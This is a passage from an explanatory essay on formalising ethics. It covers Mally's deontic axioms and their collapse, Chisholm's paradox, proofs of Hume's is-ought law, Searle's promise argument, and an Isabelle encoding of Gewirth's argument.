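He thought a few principles did survive. One is that if it is right for me to treat you in some way, it is right for you to treat me that way too, unless we or our circumstances differ in a relevant way. Another is that I should not care less about my future than about my present merely because it comes later. The third is that one person's good matters no more than another's from the point of view of the universe, so a rational being should aim at the good of everyone.

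The first is very hard to deny, but it does not specify which differences are relevant, and a slaveholder would claim a relevant difference between himself and his slaves. The third has much more content. Sidgwick combined it with the view that only happiness is good in itself, and arrived at utilitarianism. But the third axiom is also much easier to doubt. Many people think that parents should care more about their own children than about strangers, and not just because this tends to work out best for everyone.

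Sidgwick could not resolve the conflict between aiming at the good of everyone and pursuing self-interest. Suppose a woman on a pier can save two strangers from drowning, but will almost certainly die in the attempt. If she should aim at the good of everyone, she should jump in. Sidgwick found it just as evident that a person can reasonably make her own happiness her ultimate goal, because the difference between her and other people is real and it is her own life that she has to live. On that principle, she should stay on the pier.

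The two principles together therefore fail the third test, but the test doesn't show which one to reject. The fourth test doesn't help much either. If disagreement among competent people disqualifies an axiom, it rules out both principles, since plenty of them deny that self-interest is an ultimate principle of reason and plenty deny the principle of universal good.

A God who rewarded virtue would remove the conflict, because the woman would then serve her own interests by jumping in. Sidgwick did not think ethics alone could show that such a God exists. He ended the first edition by concluding that the attempt to construct a perfect ideal of rational conduct was bound to fail, though he softened this in later editions. Alan Gewirth later tried to show that self-interested agents are committed to morality simply because they act.

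### Mally's five axioms

Mally could use the symbolic logic of Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, which the earlier authors lacked. His work began with a political term. Mally wrote that in 1919 everybody was using the word "self-determination", and when he tried to clarify it, he soon found that he first had to clarify "ought". He called "ought" the basic concept of the whole of ethics and set out to build "an exact system of pure ethics" on axioms for it. The main modern guide to his system is the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mally's Deontic Logic*, which Lokhorst, Centrone and Minari (2026) revised in January.

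Mally wrote !A for "A ought to be". The other symbols are standard: ¬A means "not A", & means "and", and A ↔ B means that A and B are both true or both false. A → B is the material conditional, which is false only if A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever A is false or B is true, even if A and B are unrelated. Mally defined "A requires B" as A → !B, and used U as a name for whatever is unconditionally obligatory.

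| Axiom | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| I | ((A → !B) & (B → C)) → (A → !C) | If A requires B, and B implies C, then A requires C |
| II | ((A → !B) & (A → !C)) → (A → !(B & C)) | If A requires B and A requires C, then A requires both together |
| III | (A → !B) ↔ !(A → B) | A requires B if and only if it ought to be that if A, then B |
| IV | !U | The unconditionally obligatory ought to be |
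| V | ¬(U → !¬U) | The unconditionally obligatory does not require its own negation |

Mally justified the first two axioms by comparing willing with wishing. You can wish for something without wishing for its unpleasant consequences, and you can wish for each of two things without wishing for both together. But if you will something rationally, you have to accept what comes with it. He defended Axiom III only as useful in proofs. He added Axiom IV because the first three imply only that *if* one thing ought to be, so should another. Axiom V rules out requirements that contradict themselves. None of this is much of an argument, and Lokhorst and Goble (2004), in *Mally's Deontic Logic*, comment that the principles just seemed plausible to him.

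### How "ought" collapsed into "is"

Mally derived 36 numbered theorems and described 13 of them as surprising. He paraphrased one as "the facts ought to be the case". He kept his axioms and concluded that he had discovered a special concept of correct willing, meaning willing in accordance with the facts.

Mally also overlooked a warning sign in the theorem "A requires A", which sounds harmless and did not surprise him. By his own definition of "requires", it is the formula A → !A, which means that whatever is the case ought to be.

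In 1939 Menger showed that A ↔ !A is a theorem of the system. His own proof was slightly different from the following one, which has two halves. The first half shows that if A is true, it ought to be:

1. Suppose that A is true.
2. Then U → A is true, because a material conditional with a true second part is always true.
3. By Axiom IV, !U is true, so A → !U is true for the same reason.
4. Axiom I takes us from A → !U and U → A to A → !A.
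5. Since A is true, !A is true.

The second half shows that if A ought to be, it is true:

1. Suppose that !A is true but A is false.
2. Then A → ¬U is true, because a material conditional with a false first part is always true.
3. U → !A is also true, because its second part is true.
4. Axiom I takes us from U → !A and A → ¬U to U → !¬U.
5. Axiom V denies exactly this, so A cannot be false.

Suppose the doctor from the first section drops the medicine on the floor. The first half implies that she ought to have dropped it, and the second half implies that she did everything she ought to have done. It follows that nobody ever does anything wrong and that every obligation has been met. Menger pointed out that one can insert or delete the sign ! anywhere in a formula without changing whether it is true.

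Mally's axioms are nevertheless consistent, because all five are true if !A is read as "A" and U is any true statement. Axiom I, for example, becomes the principle that if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. The derivations are also valid, but the system is still not about obligation. Menger's evidence for this was how people use the word "ought", along with some of Mally's own remarks about it.

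### Where the proof goes wrong

The problem comes from combining Axiom I with the material conditional. Mally's reason for the axiom was that if something ought to be, its consequences ought to be too. But in step 2 of the first half, U → A is true merely because A is true. If A is "the doctor dropped the medicine", it isn't a consequence of U in any ordinary sense. Step 2 of the second half has the same flaw, since A → ¬U is true only because A is false.

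Dagfinn Føllesdal and Risto Hilpinen suggested replacing the material conditional with strict implication, under which A implies B only if A cannot be true while B is false. This blocks the proof above, but Lokhorst and Goble found another that works. A simplified version starts from the necessary truth that if she steals, she steals. Axioms I and III imply that this conditional ought to be true. Axiom III then lets us move the "ought" inside the conditional, which gives "if she steals, she ought to steal".

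Axiom III is also a problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that Axioms I, IV and V are enough for the full collapse, and so are I, III and V. It describes IV and V as harmless by themselves and attributes the collapse mainly to I and III.

### Three ways to repair the system

Lokhorst (1999), in *Ernst Mally's Deontik (1926)*, kept all five axioms but replaced the underlying logic with relevance logic, in which A → B is provable only if A is used in deriving B. The truth of A is no longer enough for U → A, and the falsity of A is no longer enough for A → ¬U, so both halves of Menger's result fail. The proof about stealing also fails, because "if she steals, she steals" no longer follows from every premise.

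The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Mally's Deontic Logic* rule out any other proof of the collapse in the repaired system, using an interpretation that a computer program found. The interpretation has six truth values, numbered 0 to 5, of which 1, 3 and 5 count as true. Every theorem of the repaired system always has one of these three values. But if A has the value 1, !A and A → !A both have the value 0, so A → !A is not a theorem and something can be the case without being obligatory.

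Relevance logic does not solve every problem. The encyclopedia entry describes a thief, John, who ought to go to jail but is so ill that he will die if he goes. By Axiom I, John ought to die. This argument still seems to work in relevance logic, because Axiom I remains and the illness is relevant to the conclusion. The axiom wrongly turns an unfortunate fact about John's health into something that ought to happen.

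Another repair avoids this by keeping classical logic, dropping Axiom III, and weakening Axiom I. Under the weaker axiom, an obligation to bring about B extends to C only if "if B, then C" is provable from the axioms. "If John goes to jail, he will die" is true but not provable, so even if John ought to go to jail, it doesn't follow that he ought to die. The result is essentially standard deontic logic, which has odd theorems of its own. For example, it ought to be that either it is raining or it isn't.

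A third option is intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false. Only the second half of the collapse needs that assumption, so the first half survives and whatever is the case still ought to be the case. The encyclopedia entry rejects the system as a deontic logic for this reason. The system is almost identical to a logic that engineers use to verify digital circuits, where ! means roughly "correct, given certain constraints".

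One could choose between the repairs by how well they match Mally's reactions, since he recorded which theorems he found surprising. A good system would prove the theorems he found plausible and leave out the surprising ones. Lokhorst tried this in 1999, and relevance logic matched Mally's reactions on 25 of 35 theorems, compared with 22 for his original system. The encyclopedia entry translates some formulas differently and counts 12 mismatches for relevance logic and 20 for a version of standard deontic logic. Mally's original system has 13 mismatches, which are the theorems he found surprising, so it fits his reactions better than that version of standard deontic logic does.

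Hardly anyone would conclude that the original is better, so counting seems to be the wrong method. A single theorem like A ↔ !A matters more than a dozen minor oddities. But this is a judgment about what "ought" means and which mistakes are serious, and there is no formal rule for making it.

### Chisholm's paradox

Deontic logic became an established field only after Georg Henrik von Wright's work in 1951, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* treats as central to the field's emergence. In 1963 Roderick Chisholm found a problem for the standard version, using four sentences about a man called Jones. The symbolic translation below follows the Encyclopedia's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* but uses Mally's sign for "ought". The letter g stands for "Jones goes to help his neighbours" and t for "Jones tells them he is coming".

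| Sentence | Formula |
|---|---|
| 1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours | !g |
| 2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming | !(g → t) |
| 3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming | ¬g → !¬t |
| 4. He does not go | ¬g |

This story is consistent, and people often behave like Jones. But in standard deontic logic, sentences 1 and 2 imply that Jones ought to tell his neighbours he is coming, while sentences 3 and 4 imply that he ought not to. The logic has an axiom that nobody ought both to do something and not to do it, so the four formulas are inconsistent.

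Sentences 2 and 3 look so similar in English that the obvious response is to give them the same form. If we write sentence 2 as g → !t, it follows from sentence 4, because a material conditional with a false first part is true. The mere fact that Jones stays at home would then imply that if he goes, he ought to tell them. If we instead write sentence 3 as !(¬g → ¬t), it follows from sentence 1. Either change removes the contradiction, but it also makes one of the four sentences redundant, even though each of them adds something in English.

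Chisholm used the same test as Menger. The axioms of standard deontic logic are consistent and its proofs are valid, but it gives the wrong answer about a story that people understand. The data protection rules in the previous section have the same structure, with the duty to erase Peter's data in place of sentence 3. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* calls both of these "contrary-to-duty" obligations. They cover how to make the best of a situation after someone has done wrong, so any usable moral theory will need them.

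Many logicians concluded that "B ought to be, given A" is a basic notion that can't be built out of "ought" and "if". Loewer and Belzer, in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, distinguish two kinds of operator for it and argue that each captures only part of what we mean by "ought". The operators differ in when a conditional obligation becomes unconditional. With one, this happens when the condition is true, so Jones ought not to tell his neighbours he is coming. With the other, it happens when the condition ought to be true, so he ought to tell them. A logic that allows both inferences without restriction leads to the contradiction again.

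*On Chisholm's paradox* instead replaces the material conditional with a stronger one. On this view, what we ought to do depends on the best world we can still reach, not on what happens in a perfect world. This fits the story well. If Jones still has time to go, he should call his neighbours and set off. If it is too late, calling to say he is coming would only leave them waiting for help that will not arrive.

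## Whether moral conclusions can be proved from facts alone

Spinoza went from an axiom about destruction to a theorem about honesty. David Hume complained about this kind of step in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He observed that writers on morality start by arguing that God exists or by describing human affairs, connecting their terms with "is" and "is not", and then suddenly every sentence contains "ought" or "ought not". Hume thought that "ought" expresses a new relation, and that these writers should have explained how it could follow from premises that do not contain it.

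Philosophers later turned this request into Hume's law, the thesis that no set of purely descriptive statements entails a normative one. If the law is true, nobody can build a formal model of ethics from facts alone. Gillian Russell's *How to Prove Hume's Law* (2022) lists philosophers who have endorsed some form of the law and philosophers who have rejected some form of it, and Elizabeth Anscombe and Arthur Prior are on both lists.

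### Prior's dilemma

Prior, a logician from New Zealand, changed his mind in 1960 because of a pair of simple arguments. One of them widens a claim by adding an alternative to it:

- Tea-drinking is common in England.
- So tea-drinking is common in England, or every New Zealander ought to be shot.

The other eliminates an alternative:

- Tea-drinking is common in England, or every New Zealander ought to be shot.
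- Tea-drinking is not common in England.
- So every New Zealander ought to be shot.

Both arguments are valid. "A or B" is true whenever A is, and if "A or B" is true while A is false, B must be true.

If the "or" sentence is normative, the widening argument has a descriptive premise about tea and a normative conclusion. If it is descriptive, the eliminating argument has two descriptive premises and an obviously normative conclusion. Either way, a normative conclusion follows from descriptive premises, so Hume's law is false.

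One might hope to escape by changing the logic. Relevance logic, which saved Mally's system from collapse, does not accept the eliminating argument. But Humberstone (2024), in *A Farewell to Fragility*, gives a version of the dilemma that does not need it, as long as the negation of a descriptive sentence is also descriptive:

1. The "or" sentence follows from a fact about tea, so by Hume's law it is descriptive, and so is its negation.
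2. Its negation entails that it is not the case that every New Zealander ought to be shot. By Hume's law, this is descriptive too.
3. The negation of *that* is therefore descriptive. But it entails that every New Zealander ought to be shot.

Another response starts from the fact that Prior's two arguments cannot both be sound, because one assumes that tea-drinking is common in England and the other assumes that it is not. In 1988 Toomas Karmo proposed that a sentence is ethical, in given circumstances, if its truth there depends on which moral standard is correct. Tea-drinking is in fact common in England, so the "or" sentence is true whatever the moral standard, and is therefore not ethical. If the English gave up tea, its truth would depend on the moral standard, and it would become ethical. On this definition, no sound argument leads from non-ethical premises to an ethical conclusion.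 Russell objects that whether a sentence is ethical should depend only on what it means, not on whether people drink tea.

### Replacing the moral words

Charles Pigden published a different repair in 1989. Pigden explains in *Hume on Is and Ought* that people in Hume's time widely believed that everything in the conclusion of a valid argument is already in the premises. The widening argument shows that this is not quite true, because its conclusion mentions New Zealanders and its premises do not. But the argument is valid whatever the conclusion says about them, so we can replace "every New Zealander ought to be shot" with "every New Zealander is a hedgehog" and it will still be valid.

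Pigden proved that this always happens. If a non-logical expression occurs in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in the premises, we can replace it with any other expression of the same grammatical type and the argument will stay valid, because validity in logic does not depend on what the non-logical words mean. If "ought" does not occur in the premises, giving it a new meaning cannot make true premises false, so the conclusion must be true under the new meaning too. In the eliminating argument, "ought" occurs in a premise, so we can't replace it in the conclusion alone.

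The proof applies equally to subjects other than morality. It also implies, for example, that nobody can derive a substantive conclusion about hedgehogs from premises that do not mention hedgehogs. The proof assumes that "ought" is not a logical word, which deontic logicians may dispute. In standard deontic logic, it is a theorem that whatever is obligatory is permitted, so this follows from any premise. It is no longer a theorem if we replace "permitted" with "forbidden". To keep the proof, Pigden has to deny that deontic logic is really logic.

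In a 1997 book, Gerhard Schurz treats "ought" as a logical word and replaces whatever is within its scope. He proved that if a set of facts entails a conclusion containing "we ought to punish nonbelievers", the same facts also entail that conclusion with "believers" in place of "nonbelievers". An "ought" derived from facts alone therefore gives no guidance about whom to punish.

This proof works only for logics without bridge principles. A bridge principle is a premise that links descriptive statements to normative ones. Schurz identifies one in a formal system by checking whether the same letter occurs both inside and outside the scope of "ought". Mally's Axioms I and III, which are mainly responsible for the collapse of his system, are bridge principles by this test. But the principle that "ought" implies "can" is also one, and many philosophers accept it. A version of Hume's law that also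 covers logics with this principle would be better.

### Changing which worlds are ideal

Russell's models contain a set of possible worlds, one of which is the actual world. Some of these worlds are ideal, or "superb", as she calls them. "A ought to be the case" is true if A is true in every ideal world, and "A is permitted" is true if A is true in at least one.

Consider a model with four worlds, one for each combination of whether tea-drinking is common in England and whether someone has shot all the New Zealanders. In the actual world, tea-drinking is common and the New Zealanders are alive. If the ideal worlds are the two in which they are alive, "every New Zealander ought to be shot" is false. If the ideal worlds are instead the two in which they are dead, and nothing else changes, the sentence is true. "Tea-drinking is common in England" is true in both cases, because its truth depends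 only on the actual world.

Russell uses this difference to define the two kinds of sentence. A sentence is normative if there is some model in which it is true and in which we could make it false just by changing which worlds are ideal. Otherwise it is descriptive. The same definitions apply to a set of premises, which is true in a model if all its members are. The theorem is then:

> Descriptive premises do not entail a normative conclusion unless, in every model where the premises are true, the conclusion stays true however the ideal worlds are changed.

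To prove it, suppose the "unless" clause does not hold. Then there is a model in which the premises are true, and some change in which worlds are ideal produces a model in which the conclusion is false. The premises are descriptive, so they are still true after the change. The new model has true premises and a false conclusion, so the argument is invalid.

Prior's widening argument falls under the exception. Its conclusion is normative because, if tea-drinking were rare, the truth of the "or" sentence would depend on which worlds are ideal. But in every model where the premise is true, tea-drinking is common, so the "or" sentence is true whichever worlds are ideal. The eliminating argument is not a counterexample either, because its premises are normative. In a model where both are true, tea-drinking is rare and the New Zealanders are dead in every ideal world. If we change the ideal worlds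 to ones where they are alive, the "or" sentence becomes false.

The theorem is informative, though its "unless" clause may look like cheating. If the premises are descriptive, the clause holds in exactly those cases where the conclusion follows from them, so the theorem rules out no valid argument. But it shows that whenever facts entail a normative sentence, they make it true no matter which worlds are ideal. So nobody can use such a conclusion to settle a moral disagreement. If one doctor accepts Maximising and another accepts Worst-off, anything that follows from the patients' welfare numbers alone will be compatible with both views. In her 2023 book on the subject, quoted by Humberstone, Russell answers the charge of triviality by saying that Hume's law was never an esoteric piece of mathematics, so an accessible proof counts in its favour.

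### The same problem with general claims

Bertrand Russell claimed in 1918 that nobody can infer a general proposition from particular ones alone. *Barriers to Implication* (2010), by Greg Restall and Gillian Russell, treats this as a platitude like Hume's law, and Prior's trick works equally well against it. Pigden (2025), reviewing Gillian Russell's book *Barriers to Entailment*, gives an example about the Apostles, a Cambridge discussion society. "Moore was an Apostle" entails "Moore was an Apostle, or all the Cambridge spies were". If the longer sentence is general, a general conclusion follows from a particular premise. If it is particular, we can add the particular premise that Moore was not an Apostle and derive the general conclusion that all the Cambridge spies were Apostles.

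Hardly anyone would try to prove general claims from single cases, and Russell's method explains why they would be right not to. For general claims, the relevant change is adding objects to a model instead of changing which worlds are ideal. "Burgess and Maclean fled to Russia" stays true however many other spies we add. "All the Cambridge spies fled to Russia" is true in a model that contains only those two, but becomes false once we add Blunt and Cairncross, who stayed in the West. Russell also applies the method to inferences from the past to the future, and from how things are to how they must be. One general theorem covers them all, with the same "unless" clause.

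### Searle's promise

Prior's arguments are valid but useless, since nobody would adopt a moral view because of them. John Searle tried to do better. Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, starts with what a man says and ends with what he ought to do:

1. Jones says, "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars."
2. So he has promised to pay Smith.
3. So he has placed himself under an obligation to pay.
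4. So he is under an obligation to pay.
5. So he ought to pay.

Searle adds premises to fill the gaps. Step 2 requires that Jones was speaking seriously and was not drugged, hypnotised or acting in a play. Step 3 relies on the definition of promising as placing oneself under an obligation to do what one promises. Steps 4 and 5 each need the premise that other things are equal, since something may release Jones from the obligation or outweigh it. Searle maintains that none of these premises has to be a moral one.

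The premise that other things are equal looks like an exception. Thomson and Thomson (1969), in *How not to derive 'ought' from 'is'*, examine the two steps that depend on it. As Pigden reconstructs their objection, other things are equal only if Jones has no more important obligation, such as using the money to save a relative from destitution, so the premise is a moral claim. Searle had anticipated this and thought it enough that nobody in fact has a reason to offer against paying. If that fails, we can move the condition into the conclusion, which becomes "other things being equal, Jones ought to pay". The second reply seems right, because this weaker conclusion is still a moral claim that people can disagree about.

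Step 3 is a better place to attack the argument. Searle compares asking whether one ought to keep one's promises to asking whether triangles have three sides. But William Godwin argued in 1793 that promises do not create obligations. He reasoned that if what you promised is right, you should do it whether or not you promised, and if it is wrong, promising does not make it right. His view is eccentric, but he clearly understood what a promise is, whereas someone who doubts that triangles have three sides doesn't understand what a triangle is.

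Pigden, who credits the underlying idea to R. M. Hare, compares promising to duelling. When Lord Winchilsea publicly accused the Duke of Wellington of plotting against Protestantism, Wellington challenged him to a duel. Under the rules of duelling, Winchilsea then had an obligation to fight or apologise. We can accept this as a fact about the rules and still think that nobody has a moral obligation to duel. In the same way, it follows from what Jones said that he ought to pay *according to the rules of promising*. To conclude that he morally ought to pay, we need to add that people morally ought to follow those rules.

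Searle, who later argued that obligations are essentially contractual, could point out that Jones agreed to be bound and Winchilsea did not. Pigden answers that people have always recognised obligations they never agreed to, such as those to their parents. In Greek myth, Orestes was obliged both to avenge his father by killing his mother and not to kill her, and he had consented to neither obligation.

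Even if Searle were right about promising, he would not have refuted the theorems. "Fritz is a bachelor, so Fritz has no wife" is a good argument because of what "bachelor" means, but to make it valid by logic alone, we have to add the premise that no bachelor has a wife. Searle's definition of promising would be a bridge principle that plays the same role as this premise. Pigden considers it proved that logic alone never leads from facts to moral conclusions. He distinguishes this from the much more controversial claim that no definition can provide a bridge.

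Hume probably accepted only the first claim. He defined virtue as whatever mental action or quality gives a spectator "the pleasing sentiment of approbation", which would let us infer what is virtuous from facts about people's feelings. Pigden thinks this definition is wrong, because even a well-informed and impartial spectator could conceivably approve of something that is not a virtue.

### "Ought" implies "can", read backwards

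George Mavrodes raised another problem in 1964. Suppose that the doctor cannot cure all three of her patients. If people can do whatever they ought to do, then it is false that she ought to cure all three. This argument draws a conclusion about her obligations from a premise about her abilities.

On Russell's definition, the negation of a normative sentence is always normative, since we can reverse any change of ideal worlds. The absence of an obligation is therefore a normative matter. Even if one rejects this, the same reasoning also leads to a principle with no "not" in it, that whatever is necessarily the case is permitted.

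Russell instead accepts that the argument is valid and treats it as an exception. In her models, every ideal world is a possible world. If there is no possible world in which the doctor cures everyone, there is no ideal world in which she does, whichever worlds we count as ideal. Facts can therefore rule out an obligation by making it impossible to fulfil. This shortens the doctor's list of options, but it doesn't help her choose between dividing the medicine and concentrating it, because she can do either.

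In *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, Peter Vranas (2010) raised a similar objection to Restall and Russell's earlier theorem, which had no "unless" clause. He points out that "A is necessary" is descriptive by their definition but entails "A is obligatory", which is normative. For example, if it is necessary that two plus two is four, then in their models it is also obligatory that two plus two is four. Russell's newer theorem handles this case the same way as the doctor's.

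Vranas thought his other objection was more important. The earlier theorem counted a sentence as normative only if, in *every* model where it is true, some change could make it false. "If Jane is a citizen, she ought to vote" fails this test because, in a model where Jane is not a citizen, it is true regardless of what is ideal. It isn't descriptive either, and the same is true of "Every citizen ought to vote." The theorem therefore did not cover some ordinary moral claims.

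The newer definition counts Jane's conditional as normative because it requires only *some* model in which a change makes the sentence false. This creates another exception, since "Jane is not a citizen" entails "if Jane is a citizen, she ought to vote". But it also entails "if Jane is a citizen, she ought to commit murder". Vranas regards such entailments as vacuous, and Russell's "unless" clause covers both.

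### Finding the normative premise

Let us call a moral conclusion substantive if the facts do not already make it true under every choice of ideal worlds. Anyone who derives a substantive moral conclusion must have used a normative premise or a bridge principle somewhere. For the doctor it was Maximising. In a longer derivation it can be hard to find, partly because a normative premise need not contain any moral words. Humberstone discusses an example of Karmo's:

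- Everything that Alfie says is true.
- Alfie says that everyone ought to be sincere.
- So everyone ought to be sincere.

The first premise is normative by Russell's definition, although it does not mention morality. Alfie makes moral claims, and the premise is true only if those claims are, so its truth can depend on which worlds are ideal. The second premise only reports what Alfie said. An argument that starts from the premise that everything in a sacred book is true works in the same way.

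Humberstone complains that Russell classifies premises as a set rather than one at a time, which obscures what each premise contributes. This is not a problem for finding the normative premise, though, because a normative set always has at least one normative member. If every premise is descriptive, each stays true when we change the ideal worlds, so the whole set does too.

A definition can also contain a moral assumption. In Lean, the doctor could *define* "right" to mean "such that no available act produces more total welfare". Maximising would then no longer appear when she lists the axioms behind her proof, because the list doesn't include definitions. Her conclusion would follow from the welfare numbers, but only in this new sense of "right". To use it as moral advice, she would have to assume that acts which are right in this sense are also morally right, which is Maximising again.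 Spinoza similarly used "virtue" as another word for power.

Some philosophers have tried more ambitious ways to supply the missing premise. Gewirth looked for it in the nature of action. Some naturalists hold that moral properties are identical to natural ones. If they are, a statement of that identity would be a bridge principle.

### Truth and necessity

Pigden argues in his review that the proofs of Hume's law don't support non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgments express attitudes and not beliefs. Some philosophers have taken the law as evidence for this view because it would explain why we can't deduce moral judgments from facts. But we can't deduce general claims from particular ones either, or claims about the future from claims about the past, and nobody concludes that "all the Cambridge spies fled to Russia" is neither true nor false. Schurz's theorem also applies to "Smith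 believes that", as long as the logic has no bridge principles for belief, yet statements about what Smith believes are clearly true or false.

Hume's law is also compatible with the view that other facts determine the moral facts. Many philosophers think that two acts cannot differ morally unless they differ in some other way. If so, the other facts, taken together, would guarantee the moral ones. Pigden argues that this doesn't contradict the law, because the guarantee would not be a matter of logic. If a glass contains water, it must contain hydrogen, but to deduce this we need a premise from chemistry. Likewise, "if an act has these consequences, it is wrong" could be true in every possible world without being a truth of logic. Anyone who knew it was true could use it as a bridge principle to derive moral conclusions from facts, but they would have to learn it some way other than by deducing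 it from the facts.

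## Whether acting at all commits an agent to morality

A substantive moral conclusion needs a normative premise, and people who disagree about morality will usually disagree about the premise too. One way around this is to find a premise that nobody can deny without contradicting themselves. A man who shouts "I am not making a sound" refutes himself by shouting it. If denying some value judgment were self-refuting in the same way, even an amoralist, who doesn't care about right and wrong, would have to accept whatever follows from that judgment.

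The American philosopher Alan Gewirth thought that everyone who acts makes such a judgment. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), he argued that all agents must want the things that make action possible, must claim a right to them, and must then grant the same right to every other agent.

### Gewirth's argument

Suppose Agnes is taking apples to market, and Brian would like to lock her in a cellar and sell the apples himself. Gewirth's argument consists of things that Agnes has to accept:

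1. I act voluntarily for a purpose.
2. My purpose is good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods.
5. So I have a right to them.
6. So every agent has a right to freedom and well-being.

Gewirth called the resulting moral rule the Principle of Generic Consistency. It requires everyone to respect the freedom and well-being of the people their actions affect, as well as their own.

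Agnes can't sincerely deny the first premise, because she would be denying it for some purpose, such as winning the argument. "Good" in the second premise means only that she values her purpose enough to act on it, so Brian's plan is "good" in this sense too. Well-being includes life, mental stability, and things that make success more likely, such as accurate information.

Rights first appear in step 5. Pomona College's *Gewirth's Argument* (2019), a handout for a course on ethical theory, sets out the reasoning as a proof by contradiction. Suppose Agnes denies that other people ought to leave her freedom and well-being alone. Then she accepts that they may take these things away, and therefore that it is permissible for her not to have them. This contradicts step 4, in which she holds that she must have them.

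For step 6, suppose Agnes says that she has the right because she is clever. She would then have to accept losing it if she became stupid. But she was supposed to claim the right simply as an agent, whatever else is true of her. Being an agent must therefore be enough to have the right, and Brian is also an agent.

Gewirth claims only that Agnes must regard selling apples as good, not that it is good. He called this the "dialectically necessary" method. It lets him start from a value judgment, so he does not have to derive an "ought" from plain facts. But if the argument works, it directly shows that every agent must *accept* the principle, and it takes a further step to show that the principle is true.

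### The argument in Isabelle

In *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018) encoded Gewirth's argument in Isabelle. They used a deontic logic by José Carmo and Andrew Jones that can handle contrary-to-duty obligations, the kind that cause Chisholm's paradox.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also needed an unusual notion of validity. "I act for a purpose" is not a necessary truth, since Agnes might never have been born, but it is supposed to be true whenever an agent thinks it. The philosopher David Kaplan developed a logic for sentences like this, such as "I am here now", which is true whenever anyone says it, although the speaker could have been somewhere else. In the Isabelle version, a context consists of a speaker and a possible world, and a sentence is "indexically valid" if it is true in every context. They treat such sentences as true a priori,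 and use them to represent the kind of necessity Gewirth had in mind.

The main axioms are as follows:

| Axiom | In words | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Goodness 1 | If I act for a purpose, it is good for me | Gewirth |
| Goodness 2 | If a purpose is good for me, so is whatever I need for it | Gewirth |
| Goodness 3 | Anything possible ought to be the case, given that it is a priori good for someone | Added |
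| Universal need | Everyone needs freedom and well-being for every purpose | Gewirth |
| Contingency | Everyone could have freedom and well-being, and could lack them | Added |
| Ought implies ought to can | If something ought to be the case, it ought to be possible | Added, though close to a passage in Gewirth |
| Interference | Somebody interferes with a state of affairs if and only if it is not possible | Added |
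| Essential agency | Anyone who is an agent in one context is an agent in all of them | Added |

They then define a right. Agnes has a right to something if and only if it ought to be the case that nobody interferes with her having it.

Once freedom and well-being are a priori good for Agnes, the rest of the proof is short:

1. By Goodness 3, Agnes ought to have freedom and well-being.
2. So it ought to be possible for her to have them, because ought implies ought to can.
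3. By the interference axiom, "it is possible" is equivalent to "nobody interferes", so it ought to be the case that nobody interferes.
4. By definition, she has a right to them.

The first version, from October 2018, showed that every agent must accept "I have a right to my freedom and well-being". In April 2019, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added a proof of the stronger result that every agent must accept that *all* agents have this right. Isabelle checks the whole proof in under a second on an ordinary laptop.

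Isabelle's model finder also showed that the axioms are consistent, by finding an interpretation with one context, one individual and two possible worlds. It needs two worlds because the individual has freedom and well-being in one and lacks them in the other. One individual is enough to prove consistency, but it is an odd setting for a theory of rights, because "nobody interferes" also covers the right-holder and her right therefore holds only against herself.

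In *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller use Gewirth's argument to demonstrate their method. They assess only whether the argument is logically valid, and do not claim to have vindicated Gewirth. The automated provers revealed problems in the argument, which Benzmüller and colleagues describe as minor.

That seems too generous, because some of the added axioms are big assumptions. The interference axiom implies that if Agnes has an incurable illness that makes well-being impossible for her, somebody must be interfering with her well-being. Goodness 3 is more important. Goodness 1 and 2 are about what agents value, since Gewirth lists "good for me" as a way of saying that I am motivated to achieve something. Goodness 3 is a bridge principle that leads from what agents value to what ought to be the case. Fuenmayor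 and Benzmüller added it to represent the idea of "seeking the good", and call it the weakest premise they could find that makes the argument work.

### Why everything possible becomes obligatory

Goodness 3 is so strong that it implies that everything possible is a priori good for Agnes, and for everyone else, and ought to be the case. Instead of an ordinary "if", it uses the conditional obligation of Carmo and Jones's logic, "A ought to be the case, given B", which can hold only if A and B can be true together. The axiom asserts this obligation for every possible A, with "A is a priori good for Agnes" as B. So for every possible A, there must be some world in which A is a priori good for Agnes. But what is a priori good depends on all the contexts at once, so if A is a priori good for Agnes in one world, it is a priori good for her in every world.

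Under these axioms, the doctor from the first section, who could drop the medicine or keep hold of it, both ought to drop it and ought not to. The axioms are still consistent, because this logic combines two obligations only if it is possible to fulfil both. Under the same axioms, people also have a right to anything they could either have or lack, so a slave has a right to be free and the slaveholder has a right to keep him.

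The published proof depends on this flaw. To show that freedom and well-being are a priori good for Agnes, it uses Goodness 3, the possibility of having freedom and well-being, and the rule that A and B must be jointly possible. It does not use the premise that Agnes acts for a purpose, so it would also work for someone who never did anything. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller checked that their logic avoids the collapse of "ought" into "is" that ruined Mally's system, but they did so before adding the axioms about goodness.

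An ordinary conditional would fix the problem: *if* something is possible and a priori good for someone, it ought to be the case. The proof then needs Gewirth's first premise. If Agnes acts for a purpose, essential agency makes her an agent in every context. So in every context she has some purpose that is good for her, and she needs freedom and well-being to achieve it. Freedom and well-being are therefore a priori good for her, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

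The repaired proof is valid, but an egoist would still reject Goodness 3. In the formal language, "good" always means good for a particular person, such as Agnes or Brian, while "ought" isn't relative to anyone. The axiom therefore lets us infer from what is good for Agnes what ought to be the case, and the result binds Brian as much as it binds her. If "ought" were also relative to a person, we could prove that from Agnes's standpoint nobody ought to interfere with Agnes, and that from Brian's standpoint nobody ought to interfere with Brian. Brian could accept both conclusions and still interfere with Agnes.

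### Whether a need creates a right

Many critics make the same objection without formal logic. They agree that Agnes needs her freedom and that it would be irrational for her not to protect it. But they deny that one person's need for freedom gives anyone else a reason to respect it. Bernard Williams presented an influential version of this objection.
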